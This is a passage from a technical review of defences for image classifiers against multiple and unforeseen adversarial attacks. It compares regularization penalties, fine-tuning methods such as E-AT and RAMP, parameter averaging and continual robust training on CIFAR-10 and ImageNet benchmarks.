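Their main CIFAR-10 experiment trained a ResNet-18 on four domains: clean images and images perturbed by three gradient attacks (ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ∞ DeepFool and ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner, or CW). They first trained on the average loss, then added the variance penalty once accuracy on these domains had levelled off or peaked. They also added REx to multi steepest descent (MSD), which at each step takes whichever ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ step raises the loss most.

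| Test | ℓ∞ training | Average | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| CW | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| All attacks in the ensemble | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| Attacks that no model trained on | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 30.3% |
| StAdv | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
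| ReColor | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |

The paper's headline gain, from 16.9% to 23.5% on the full ensemble, compares the best REx model with plain ℓ∞ training. The penalty itself has a larger effect, since the same model trained without it reached only 14.2%. But the advantage over ℓ∞ training comes from the CW attack, which the REx model had trained on and the ℓ∞ model had not. On the ensemble of attacks that no model had trained on, ℓ∞ training scored one point higher.

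Two of the four attacks in that last ensemble search the same ℓ∞ ball as the PGD attack used in training, so they test robustness to a new search method more than to a new threat model. The results under StAdv and ReColor are better evidence for robustness to unforeseen attacks. REx beat ℓ∞ training by 19.7 points under StAdv and 13.0 points under ReColor.

Ibrahim and colleagues left a stronger version of CW out of the ensembles because they considered its settings too strong. No model had more than 5.3% accuracy under it, so including it would have capped every ensemble result at 5.3%. They also left out a very strong PGD attack in the experiments on handwritten digits, where REx raised ensemble accuracy from 3.4% to 25.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%.

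### Sixteen models under 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench, the 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, compares VR with methods from several research groups. All three designers of VR co-wrote the benchmark paper, so it is not an independent check, but it evaluates every model on the same attacks.

Single-digit union accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a single attack that no network could resist would make it low for every defence. MultiRobustBench corrects for this by scoring each model relative to a network trained on the attack in question. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, while the best worst-case score was 3.30, from PAT-VR. The failures are therefore not just a result of attacks that no network can resist.

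A model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, with extra data, has the highest average score. A model by Jin and Rinard that never trained on adversarial examples ranks third on worst-case score, at 2.47. It was trained with a penalty that limits how much random changes to an image alter which units in the network are active. Its ranking agrees with the UR and GR results, in which random noise also improved robustness to unseen attacks.

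VR did better on a measure of how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues define the difficulty s(P) of an attack P as the error of a ResNet-18 trained on it. The stability constant is the largest value of

|acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where acc is the tested model's accuracy, P₁ is an attack covered by its training, and P₂ is any attack in the benchmark whose difficulty differs by at most three percentage points. Lower values are better.

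| Source | Adversarial training | TRADES | VR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | 2,309.5 | 2,164.0 | 1,801.0 |
| ℓ2 | 1,110.0 | 940.3 | 904.7 |
| LPIPS | 5,823.0 | Not tested | 4,947.0 |

VR lowered the constant by 15 to 22% compared with adversarial training on the same source. The values are large because the denominator, the difference in difficulty between two attacks, can be tiny. For example, a drop of 36 points divided by a difference of 0.02 points gives 1,800. Small errors in measuring difficulty can therefore change the constant a lot, so the consistent direction of the result is more informative than its size.

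Extra data may affect this measure more than the penalty does. A larger ℓ2-trained network that used a million synthetic images had a constant of 457.7, about half that of the VR network. In a separate test on ResNet-18 networks, Dai and colleagues found that adding such images lowered the constant and raised average scores for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. The worst-case score did not rise with either, and it fell with ℓ2 training. Longer training also raised average scores but lowered worst-case scores.

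### Limits of a fixed list of attacks

The networks in these comparisons were not trained on the "unseen" attacks, but researchers already knew about them. StAdv dates from 2018, and ReColor and the first ImageNet-UA attacks date from 2019. Anyone who designs a penalty today knows that StAdv is the usual weak point of ℓp-trained networks, and a method that fails against it is less likely to be published. The results may therefore overstate how well a method would work against an attack that nobody has invented yet.

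Average accuracy also depends on which attacks are on the list. With the ℓ∞ source, dropping StAdv and ReColor would remove nearly all of the penalties' benefit on unseen attacks, while adding more spatial attacks would probably increase it. The list is not a random sample of the attacks that developers will face, so the average does not estimate how a network will do against the next one. A real attacker can also study the finished network and design an attack for it, whereas these tests use published attacks with standard settings.

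Another problem is that a developer without access to the unseen attacks could not have known which λ was best. The main comparison uses the largest λ that Dai and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 for each of ALR and UR, which gave the highest union accuracy. Choosing λ by accuracy under the known ℓ2 attack would have given λ = 0.2 for ALR, with a union accuracy of 1.78% instead of 5.94%, and λ = 1 for UR, with 2.48% instead of 6.23%. When the known attack was ℓ∞, the same rule would have ruled out UR, because every λ they tried lowered accuracy under that attack.

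## Experiments that fine-tune a robust model for a new attack

The best regularized network in the 12-attack comparison still failed on nearly 92% of pictures. Developers who know the new attack can fine-tune a model on it, which means training an existing model for a short further period instead of starting again from random parameters. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, fine-tuned networks that resisted attacks in one ℓp ball so that they would resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. On CIFAR-10 this took three epochs (passes through the training data), compared with the 80 they used to train a small network from scratch. The networks became far more robust to the new attacks but usually lost some robustness to the old one.

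### Training on several norms

The threat model in these experiments is the union of the usual ℓ∞ ball (radius 8/255), the usual ℓ2 ball (radius 0.5) and an ℓ1 ball (radius 12). Since none of the three contains another, training has to search all of them for high losses. Four existing methods do this: MAX and AVG (Tramèr and Boneh), MSD (Maini, Wong and Kolter), and stochastic adversarial training, or SAT (Madaan, Shin and Hwang).

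| Method | What the model trains on | Cost compared with one norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAX | For each picture, whichever of the three attacks has the highest loss | Nearly 3 times |
| AVG | All three attacks, with their losses averaged | Nearly 3 times |
| MSD | One attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the step with the highest loss | About 2 times |
| SAT | One randomly chosen norm for each batch | The same |

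If the three attacks on a picture reach losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9, MAX trains only on the one with loss 1.9, while AVG trains on all three. MSD needs less computation because it computes only one gradient per step, although it must run the model on three candidate pictures.

Croce and Hein added a fifth method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. They fine-tuned the same ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method and averaged the results over five random seeds.

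| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

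MAX, MSD and E-AT are within half a point of each other on union accuracy, with standard deviations of up to 0.8 points, so the experiment does not show which is most accurate. Fine-tuning with E-AT for three epochs takes eight minutes. Training the same network from scratch with MAX gives 44.0% union accuracy, less than two points more, but its 80 epochs take over ten hours at the speed in the table. The comparison excludes the time spent training the original ℓ∞ model, which a developer responding to a new attack would already have.

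### Why ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can be enough

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, yet its ℓ2 accuracy matches that of the methods that do. Croce and Hein offer a geometric explanation.

Robustness in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls does not by itself guarantee much ℓ2 robustness. A perturbation lies outside both balls only if it changes at least one pixel value by more than 8/255 and its absolute changes add up to more than 12. The perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that does this changes one value by just over 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 0.004. Its norm is about 0.22, well short of the 0.5 that the developer wants, and an arbitrary classifier that is robust in both balls could still fail on it.

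An affine classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, cannot fail there because its boundary between two classes is flat. If both balls lie entirely on the correct side, so does every point on a straight line between them. Together, these points form the convex hull of the two balls, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull is much bigger.

A short calculation gives its size. Suppose the correct class leads by m, and let w be the weights that determine this lead.

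- An ℓ1 attacker can reduce the lead by at most 12 · max|wᵢ|.
- An ℓ∞ attacker can reduce it by at most (8/255) · Σ|wᵢ|.
- An ℓ2 attacker with radius r can reduce it by at most r · ‖w‖₂.

Since ‖w‖₂² is never more than max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|, a model that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers must satisfy

‖w‖₂ < m / √(12 · 8/255) ≈ m / 0.614

The ℓ2 attacker therefore needs a radius above 0.614. Croce and Hein give the radius as 0.6178, but their exact formula also gives 0.614 for these ball sizes. Both are well above 0.5.

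For neural networks this is only a conjecture, because a ReLU network is piecewise affine and an attack can cross from one piece into another. Croce and Hein tested the idea by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with several pairs of ball sizes whose product was constant. The hull radius was about the same for every pair, while the radius guaranteed by the union alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The ℓ2 robustness of the networks was similar throughout, as expected if it depends on the hull radius. During MAX training, the ℓ2 attack almost never had the highest loss and so was almost never used.

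The condition fails on handwritten digits. With the usual limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ1, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 1.7, which is smaller than the usual ℓ2 limit of 2. E-AT had 56.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which trains on them.

### The sampling rule

E-AT chooses the norm for each batch at random, but it favours the one against which the model is currently weaker. If e₁ and e∞ are the model's error rates under the two attacks, the probability of choosing ℓ1 is

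e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

Suppose an ℓ∞-trained model misclassifies 90% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 45% under ℓ∞ attacks. The rule splits batches in proportion to these error rates, so the model trains on ℓ1 in two-thirds of the batches and on ℓ∞ in the rest. If the ℓ1 error later falls to 55% while the ℓ∞ error rises to 55%, each norm gets half the batches. The error rates are running averages over training batches, so the rule requires no extra attacks. Dai and colleagues later applied it to longer sequences of attacks.

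The rule contributes little here. When Croce and Hein replaced it with an even split, union accuracy did not change for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, but fell from 39.4% to 38.9% for an ℓ2-trained one and from 40.3% to 39.6% for an ℓ1-trained one. An ℓ1-trained network starts out weak against ℓ∞ attacks, the hardest of the three at these sizes, so it has the most to gain from extra ℓ∞ batches.

### Larger networks and ImageNet

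Because E-AT takes little compute, Croce and Hein could apply it to some of the most robust networks that other groups had published. They fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbation limits on ImageNet were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer, a different design from the ResNets. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

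| Network and original attack | Data | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | 22.0 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 55.7 | 22.0 → 40.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
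| XCiT-S, ℓ∞ | ImageNet | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

Once the ℓ1 attack became known, the large ℓ∞ network's loss on known attacks, measured as error rate, would be at least 0.919. Three epochs of fine-tuning would reduce it to 0.488. This change is much larger than any produced by a regularization penalty for unknown attacks, but fine-tuning also lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 test images, so a union accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

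Fine-tuning still takes hours at this scale. An epoch took over 10,000 seconds for the large CIFAR-10 network with its extra training data, so three epochs took more than eight hours. One ImageNet epoch took 13.5 hours. The grace period Δt would have to cover this training time and the time developers need to test the result.

Most of the gain in union accuracy comes in the first few epochs of fine-tuning. An ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 reached 42.8% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch and 43.4% after three. A ResNet-18 reached 41.2% after three epochs, 43.1% after five and 43.2% after fifteen.

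### Training on the new attack alone

A developer might instead fine-tune on the new attack and nothing else. Croce and Hein did this with the same ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16.

| Fine-tuning for three epochs | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| ℓ1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| ℓ2 only | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

After fine-tuning, the network reached 70.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, 9.9 points above the best earlier result, though it was also larger and had more training data than the previous record holder. Fine-tuning on ℓ2 brought it within two points of a network of the same design trained on ℓ2 from the start.

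Fine-tuning on ℓ1 reduced the network's ℓ∞ accuracy by nearly half, so its union accuracy can be at most 33.9%. E-AT is 11.9 points less accurate than this network under ℓ1 attacks but 20.4 points more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 likewise raised the ℓ1 accuracy of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 33.9% and lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 25.2%.

Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness to attacks that were never used in training. The ℓ2-trained WideResNet-70-16 had 34.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, but 11.4% after three epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks. A developer who tested only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this drop.

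### Starting from a network without robustness

Short fine-tuning works much less well on a network trained only on clean images. Croce and Hein applied E-AT to such a ResNet-18 and compared it with the ℓ∞-trained one.

| Starting network | Epochs of E-AT | Clean | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 3 | 82.3% | 41.2% |
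| ℓ∞-trained | 15 | 84.6% | 43.2% |

Fine-tuning the ordinary network for fifteen epochs gave lower clean and union accuracy than fine-tuning the robust one for three. The type of robustness a network starts with matters less than whether it has any. After three epochs of E-AT, a ResNet-50 from perceptual adversarial training (PAT) reached 42.3% union accuracy, compared with 41.7% for an ℓ2-trained network and 43.4% for an ℓ∞-trained one. Initial adversarial training is therefore useful even if the model later faces a different attack.

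### Attacks outside the three norms

Training on several norms also gives some protection against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks, trained from scratch with each method, against eight such attacks. The ℓ0 attack can change up to 18 pixels by any amount, the patch attack changes a 5 by 5 pixel square, and the frame attack changes the one-pixel border of the image.

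| Attack | ℓ∞ training | MAX | E-AT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | 7.3% | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 21.6% | 34.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 26.2% | 32.7% | 30.5% |
| JPEG | 5.1% | 33.5% | 38.7% |
| Fog | 36.0% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 35.9% | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| Gabor | 52.5% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Elastic | 59.4% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| Union of the eight | 2.0% | 15.3% | 15.9% |

E-AT's union accuracy is 15.9%, nearly twice the 8.6% of the best network trained on a single norm. PAT, which is designed for unseen attacks, reached 8.0%. E-AT improves on ℓ∞ training mainly in the top four rows and is slightly worse under fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic warps. The ℓ0, patch and frame attacks all make large changes to a few pixels, much as an ℓ1 attacker can, so gains there are the least surprising. The eight attacks do not include StAdv and ReColor, which separated the regularized networks most clearly.

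### Pairing the outputs across norms

E-AT preserves robustness to the old attack only by continuing to train on it. Jiang and Singh (2024) found that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness within the first epoch of fine-tuning, both with ℓ1 attacks alone and with E-AT. Their method, RAMP, penalizes differences between the model's outputs under the two attacks.

RAMP first picks the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which at the usual CIFAR-10 limits are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. For each batch it then does the following:

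1. Run both attacks on every picture.
2. Compute the MAX loss over the two attacks.
3. Find the pictures that the model still classifies correctly under ℓ∞, the old attack.
4. On those pictures only, compute the KL divergence from the class probabilities under ℓ∞ to those under ℓ1.
5. Minimize the MAX loss plus λ times the average divergence, with λ = 0.5 for fine-tuning.

Suppose a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on the ℓ∞ version of a cat picture and 0.3 on the ℓ1 version. The divergence is 0.53, which adds 0.27 to the loss for that picture. If the model is already wrong on the ℓ∞ version, the picture adds no penalty, since there is no correct output to copy. RAMP compares two altered pictures directly, whereas ALR measures from the clean picture. RAMP's penalty is therefore closer to the distance in step 2 of the proof of Theorem 3.1, before the triangle inequality loosens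 the bound.

The other part of RAMP combines gradients from clean and adversarial training. It trains two copies of the model from the same parameters for an epoch, one on clean pictures and the other on adversarially altered ones. For each layer, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates. If the cosine is positive, it multiplies the clean update by the cosine and averages the result with the adversarial update. Otherwise, it drops the clean update for that layer. For example, if a layer has two parameters, a clean update of (3, 0) and an adversarial update of (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, so the clean update becomes (2.12, 0) and the average is (1.56, 0.5).

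Jiang and Singh's published fine-tuning algorithm contains only the pairing, and they give the weight for combining updates only for training from scratch. Their fine-tuning results therefore probably come from the pairing and the MAX loss. All the networks below started from ℓ∞ training. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with E-AT, then with RAMP.

| Network and data | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
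| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.6 → 90.6 | 54.4 → 54.7 | 76.7 → 74.6 | 58.0 → 57.9 | 51.6 → 53.3 |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 68.4 → 66.0 | 38.1 → 35.7 | 51.8 → 50.2 | 23.8 → 30.0 | 23.4 → 29.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.2 → 55.6 | 26.9 → 25.1 | 39.5 → 38.3 | 18.8 → 22.4 | 17.8 → 20.9 |

The WideResNet result is what one would hope for from pairing. Accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 barely changed, but union accuracy rose by 1.7 points, so the two attacks must now succeed on more of the same images. On ImageNet, the gain came instead from higher ℓ1 accuracy. RAMP ended with lower ℓ∞ accuracy than E-AT, so it did not preserve more of the old robustness.

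The ImageNet comparison also depends on who trained the baseline. Croce and Hein reported that E-AT reached 21.7% union accuracy on the same ResNet-50, above RAMP's 20.9%, and 26.7% on XCiT-S. The two groups' training or testing must have differed, so RAMP's true advantage on these networks could be smaller than the difference in the table.

Much of RAMP's improvement over E-AT may come from its MAX loss. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, far beyond the 0.61 that the convex hull covers. E-AT, MAX and RAMP reached union accuracies of 31.5%, 36.6% and 36.9%. With an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and the usual ℓ2 limit, the figures were 57.9%, 60.0% and 60.1%. Jiang and Singh give no fine-tuning accuracy for MAX on the larger networks, so the same comparison is not possible there.

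RAMP takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT, but less time than MAX. On a ResNet-18, five epochs of E-AT and three of RAMP both gave 43.1% union accuracy. With longer training RAMP did better, reaching 44.9% after 15 epochs, compared with 43.2% for E-AT.

### Penalties during fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested whether the penalties from initial training also help during fine-tuning. They trained networks on one attack without a penalty, then used Croce and Hein's approach to fine-tune them for a second attack, with and without regularization. ALR raised union accuracy over the two attacks for most pairs, in one case by 7.85 points. UR, the penalty that uses uniform random noise, lowered union accuracy for many pairs. Its gains in initial training had come mostly on unseen attacks, whereas both attacks are known during fine-tuning.

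*S2O* (2026) penalizes correlations between a layer's parameters instead of changes in its outputs. Adding the penalty to ordinary ℓ∞ training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under PGD from 52.77% to 55.11% and made each epoch take about a fifth longer. The model was trained from scratch on one attack, so the experiment does not show how the penalty would affect forgetting.

### Mixing the parameters of several networks

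Fine-tuning produces a new network without destroying the old one, and a developer can combine the two. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned copies of a robust network on other norms and averaged their parameters. For an ℓ∞-trained network and its ℓ1-tuned copy, the average is

θ = w · θ∞ + (1 − w) · θ∞→₁

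Lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually trades ℓ∞ robustness for ℓ1 robustness. The developer can choose the balance after training and change it later without more training. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture of a network and its two fine-tuned copies had 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX. This mixture used only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which is consistent with E-AT's premise that ℓ2 training is unnecessary at these perturbation sizes.

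Linear interpolation between two networks' parameters may miss the best mixture. In *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 for ten epochs, then trained a curved path between the two sets of parameters for 50 more. They trained each point on the path against the worse of the two attacks. The best single network on the path had 41.94% union accuracy, compared with 41.08% for E-AT, a small gain for 60 extra epochs.

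Averaging the outputs of five networks from the path raised union accuracy to 51.41%, but every prediction requires running all five. These union accuracies were measured with basic PGD. An average of three networks had 45.27% union accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 42.88% using only ℓ∞ changes.

*Generalist++* (2025) trains separate networks to resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and, after 75 epochs, periodically resets them all to the weighted average of their parameters. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 46.24% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 65.09% under ℓ2, compared with 46.08% and 58.97% for MSD. The paper's "union" column is the mean of these two accuracies, so it overstates union accuracy as the term is normally used. The paper does not test ℓ1 attacks. The method trains from scratch, so it is an alternative to fine-tuning rather than a faster form of it.

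### One change, with full data and an attack on demand

Nearly all these experiments fine-tune a robust network only once, for a single new set of attacks. Doing so lowered the large WideResNet's ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. The result doesn't show whether fine-tuning for a second new attack would lower accuracy as much again, or whether the network would run out of capacity to resist all the attacks. E-AT also relies on the geometry of ℓp balls to skip attacks during training, and no similar argument allows a developer to skip StAdv or ReColor.

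The developers in these experiments also had all the original training data. Each CIFAR-10 epoch used 50,000 images, and the largest networks also trained on images from an additional pool of 500,000. Someone adapting another organisation's network may have far less data.

Finally, the developers could run every attack as often as they liked. Fine-tuning for three epochs on CIFAR-10 requires 150,000 altered pictures, each computed against the network's current parameters. A company that has only captured a few hundred altered pictures from a real attacker cannot produce these, because it doesn't have the attack procedure. The captured pictures also target the old parameters, so a network could learn to classify them correctly and still be vulnerable to new altered pictures.

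Mixing the parameters of existing networks may need less data. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the mixture of four networks that best handled each of several ImageNet variants. However, those variants contained natural changes in the images, so the experiment didn't test the mixtures against an attacker searching for their mistakes.

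## Experiments that introduce attacks one after another

Croce and Hein's networks had to adapt to new attacks only once. A model that stays in use for years may face several in turn, and each update can undo the one before. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested a method they call continual robust training (CRT), in which developers train a network on the attacks they know at the start, then fine-tune it for a few epochs whenever they learn of another. After four attacks on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on the newest attack each time had 2.49% union accuracy. Continuing to train on the earlier attacks raised this to 29.44%, and adding adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) raised it to 34.92%.

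### Four attacks and three ways to update

The attacks arrive in the order ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor. A WideResNet-28-10 is trained on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned for 10 epochs after each new attack arrives. Fine-tuning uses a learning rate of 0.001, the same as at the end of initial training, so each step changes the parameters only slightly.

Dai and colleagues compared three ways to fine-tune:

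- **New attack only.** Every batch uses the attack that has just arrived.
- **Replay.** Each batch uses one known attack, drawn at random by Croce and Hein's rule, which favours the attacks with the highest error rates.
- **MAX.** For each picture, the network trains on whichever known attack has the highest loss.

For replay in this setting, the developer keeps the training data and the attack programs and generates new adversarial examples against the current network, so none need to be stored.

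When Dai and colleagues combined replay with ALR, a penalty that limits how far an attack can move the logits, they applied it only to the attack drawn for the batch, so the computation it requires does not grow with the number of known attacks. For StAdv and ReColor, they ran each attack's own search but replaced the classification loss with the distance between the logits. The penalty weight λ was 1 in the initial ℓ2 training and 0.5 in the updates.

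### Training on the newest attack alone

The table follows one network through the sequence without replay or a penalty. Known union is the union accuracy over the attacks introduced so far.

| Latest training | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Known union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 69.70% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 41.05% |
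| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.95% |
| ReColor | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the network's ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. It also lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 28.41% to 6.09%, so the network became less robust to an attack its developers had not yet encountered. The ℓ∞ update then removed 43 of the 52 points of StAdv accuracy that StAdv training had added, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy to slightly above its starting value.

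After the ReColor update (last row), every accuracy except the one under ReColor was within four points of its value in the first row. A developer who tested only the newest attack after each update would have seen three successes, but an attacker could have gone back to StAdv and succeeded on 96% of the pictures.

Most of the forgetting happened early. Extending the StAdv update from 10 to 25 epochs lowered ℓ2 accuracy only from 45.45% to 44.17%.

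### Which updates erase robustness

A short calculation explains why an update can either damage or restore earlier robustness. Let R_old and R_new be the network's expected worst-case losses under an old and a new attack. A small training step of size η on the new attack changes the parameters by −η∇R_new, so the old loss changes by about

−η · (∇R_old · ∇R_new)

A step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. For example, if a network with two parameters has a new-attack gradient of (1, 0) and an old-attack gradient of (−0.5, 1), a step on the new attack alone with η = 0.1 lowers the new loss by 0.1 and raises the old one by 0.05. A step of the same η on the average of the two gradients, which replay approximates over many batches, lowers the old loss by 0.0375 but lowers the new one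 by only 0.025.

Dai and colleagues trained separate networks from scratch, each on a single attack and without a penalty. The results, one network per row, give a rough idea of which attacks conflict.

| Trained only on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 70.02% | 0.79% | 29.38% | 33.69% |
| StAdv | 5.48% | 56.22% | 0.07% | 5.69% |
| ℓ∞ | 59.36% | 6.34% | 50.98% | 56.27% |
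| ReColor | 37.17% | 0.01% | 7.03% | 67.48% |

Training on ℓ∞ produces a good deal of ℓ2 robustness but very little StAdv robustness, which matches the effect of the ℓ∞ update in the sequence. Training on one attack can improve robustness to a second even when training on the second reduces robustness to the first. The ℓ∞ update raised accuracy under ReColor by 21 points, but the ReColor update lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ by 12 points. A developer therefore can't predict forgetting from a single measure of how similar two attacks are, because forgetting also depends on which attack comes last.

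*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on individual attacks lowered the sum of the robust accuracies in a preliminary experiment. Here, however, the sum of the two accuracies rose from 71.8 to 100.0 points when StAdv followed ℓ2, mostly because the network had started with almost no robustness to StAdv. Whether the sum rises or falls thus depends on how much robustness the network can gain against the new attack.

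### How much the penalty preserved

Dai and colleagues ran the same sequence with ALR in the initial training and in every update, still without replay.

| Latest training, with ALR | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Known union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 69.84% |
| StAdv | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 55.04% |
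| ℓ∞ | 88.74% | 69.15% | 47.33% | 42.08% | 68.62% | 36.66% |
| ReColor | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |

The StAdv update now lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.3, and the ℓ∞ update lowered StAdv accuracy by 14.2 points instead of 43.3. Dai and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theorem on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks.

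The StAdv figures allow a less favourable reading of ALR. The regularized network had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before training on that attack. StAdv training added 13.3 points, and the ℓ∞ update then removed all of that gain and slightly more. Without ALR, the ℓ∞ update removed only about five-sixths of the gain from StAdv training. So in this step ALR gave the network a high starting accuracy, which the ℓ∞ update left nearly intact, but did not help it retain what it had learned from StAdv training. The ReColor update then reduced StAdv accuracy further below that starting level.

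The ℓ2 result is better evidence of reduced forgetting because both networks started at almost the same ℓ2 accuracy. But the penalty was used in both the initial training and the update, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

After two updates, ALR without replay had a union accuracy of 36.66%, the highest of any 10-epoch update in the main comparison. A third update nearly halved that accuracy. Replay would have looked unnecessary if the experiment had stopped at three attacks, before this drop.

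### Replay and MAX

The next table gives the union accuracy over the known attacks after each update, and the total time for the three updates.

| Update method | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor | Hours for updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 7.46 |
| New attack only + ALR | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 10.74 |
| Replay | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 7.01 |
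| Replay + ALR | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 9.69 |
| MAX | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 18.07 |

Replay accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the final union accuracy by 27 points and took no longer than training on the new attack alone. Adding ALR raised accuracy by another 5.5 points but increased training time by 2.7 hours. MAX did slightly better still, but its training time rises with every attack, from 4 hours for the StAdv update to 8.45 hours for the ReColor update. Replay with ALR took about 3 hours for each update.

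Much of ALR's benefit came before any update. The initial regularized network, trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks, which is higher than unregularized replay reached after training on all of them. Three updates with replay and ALR raised union accuracy by less than four percentage points.

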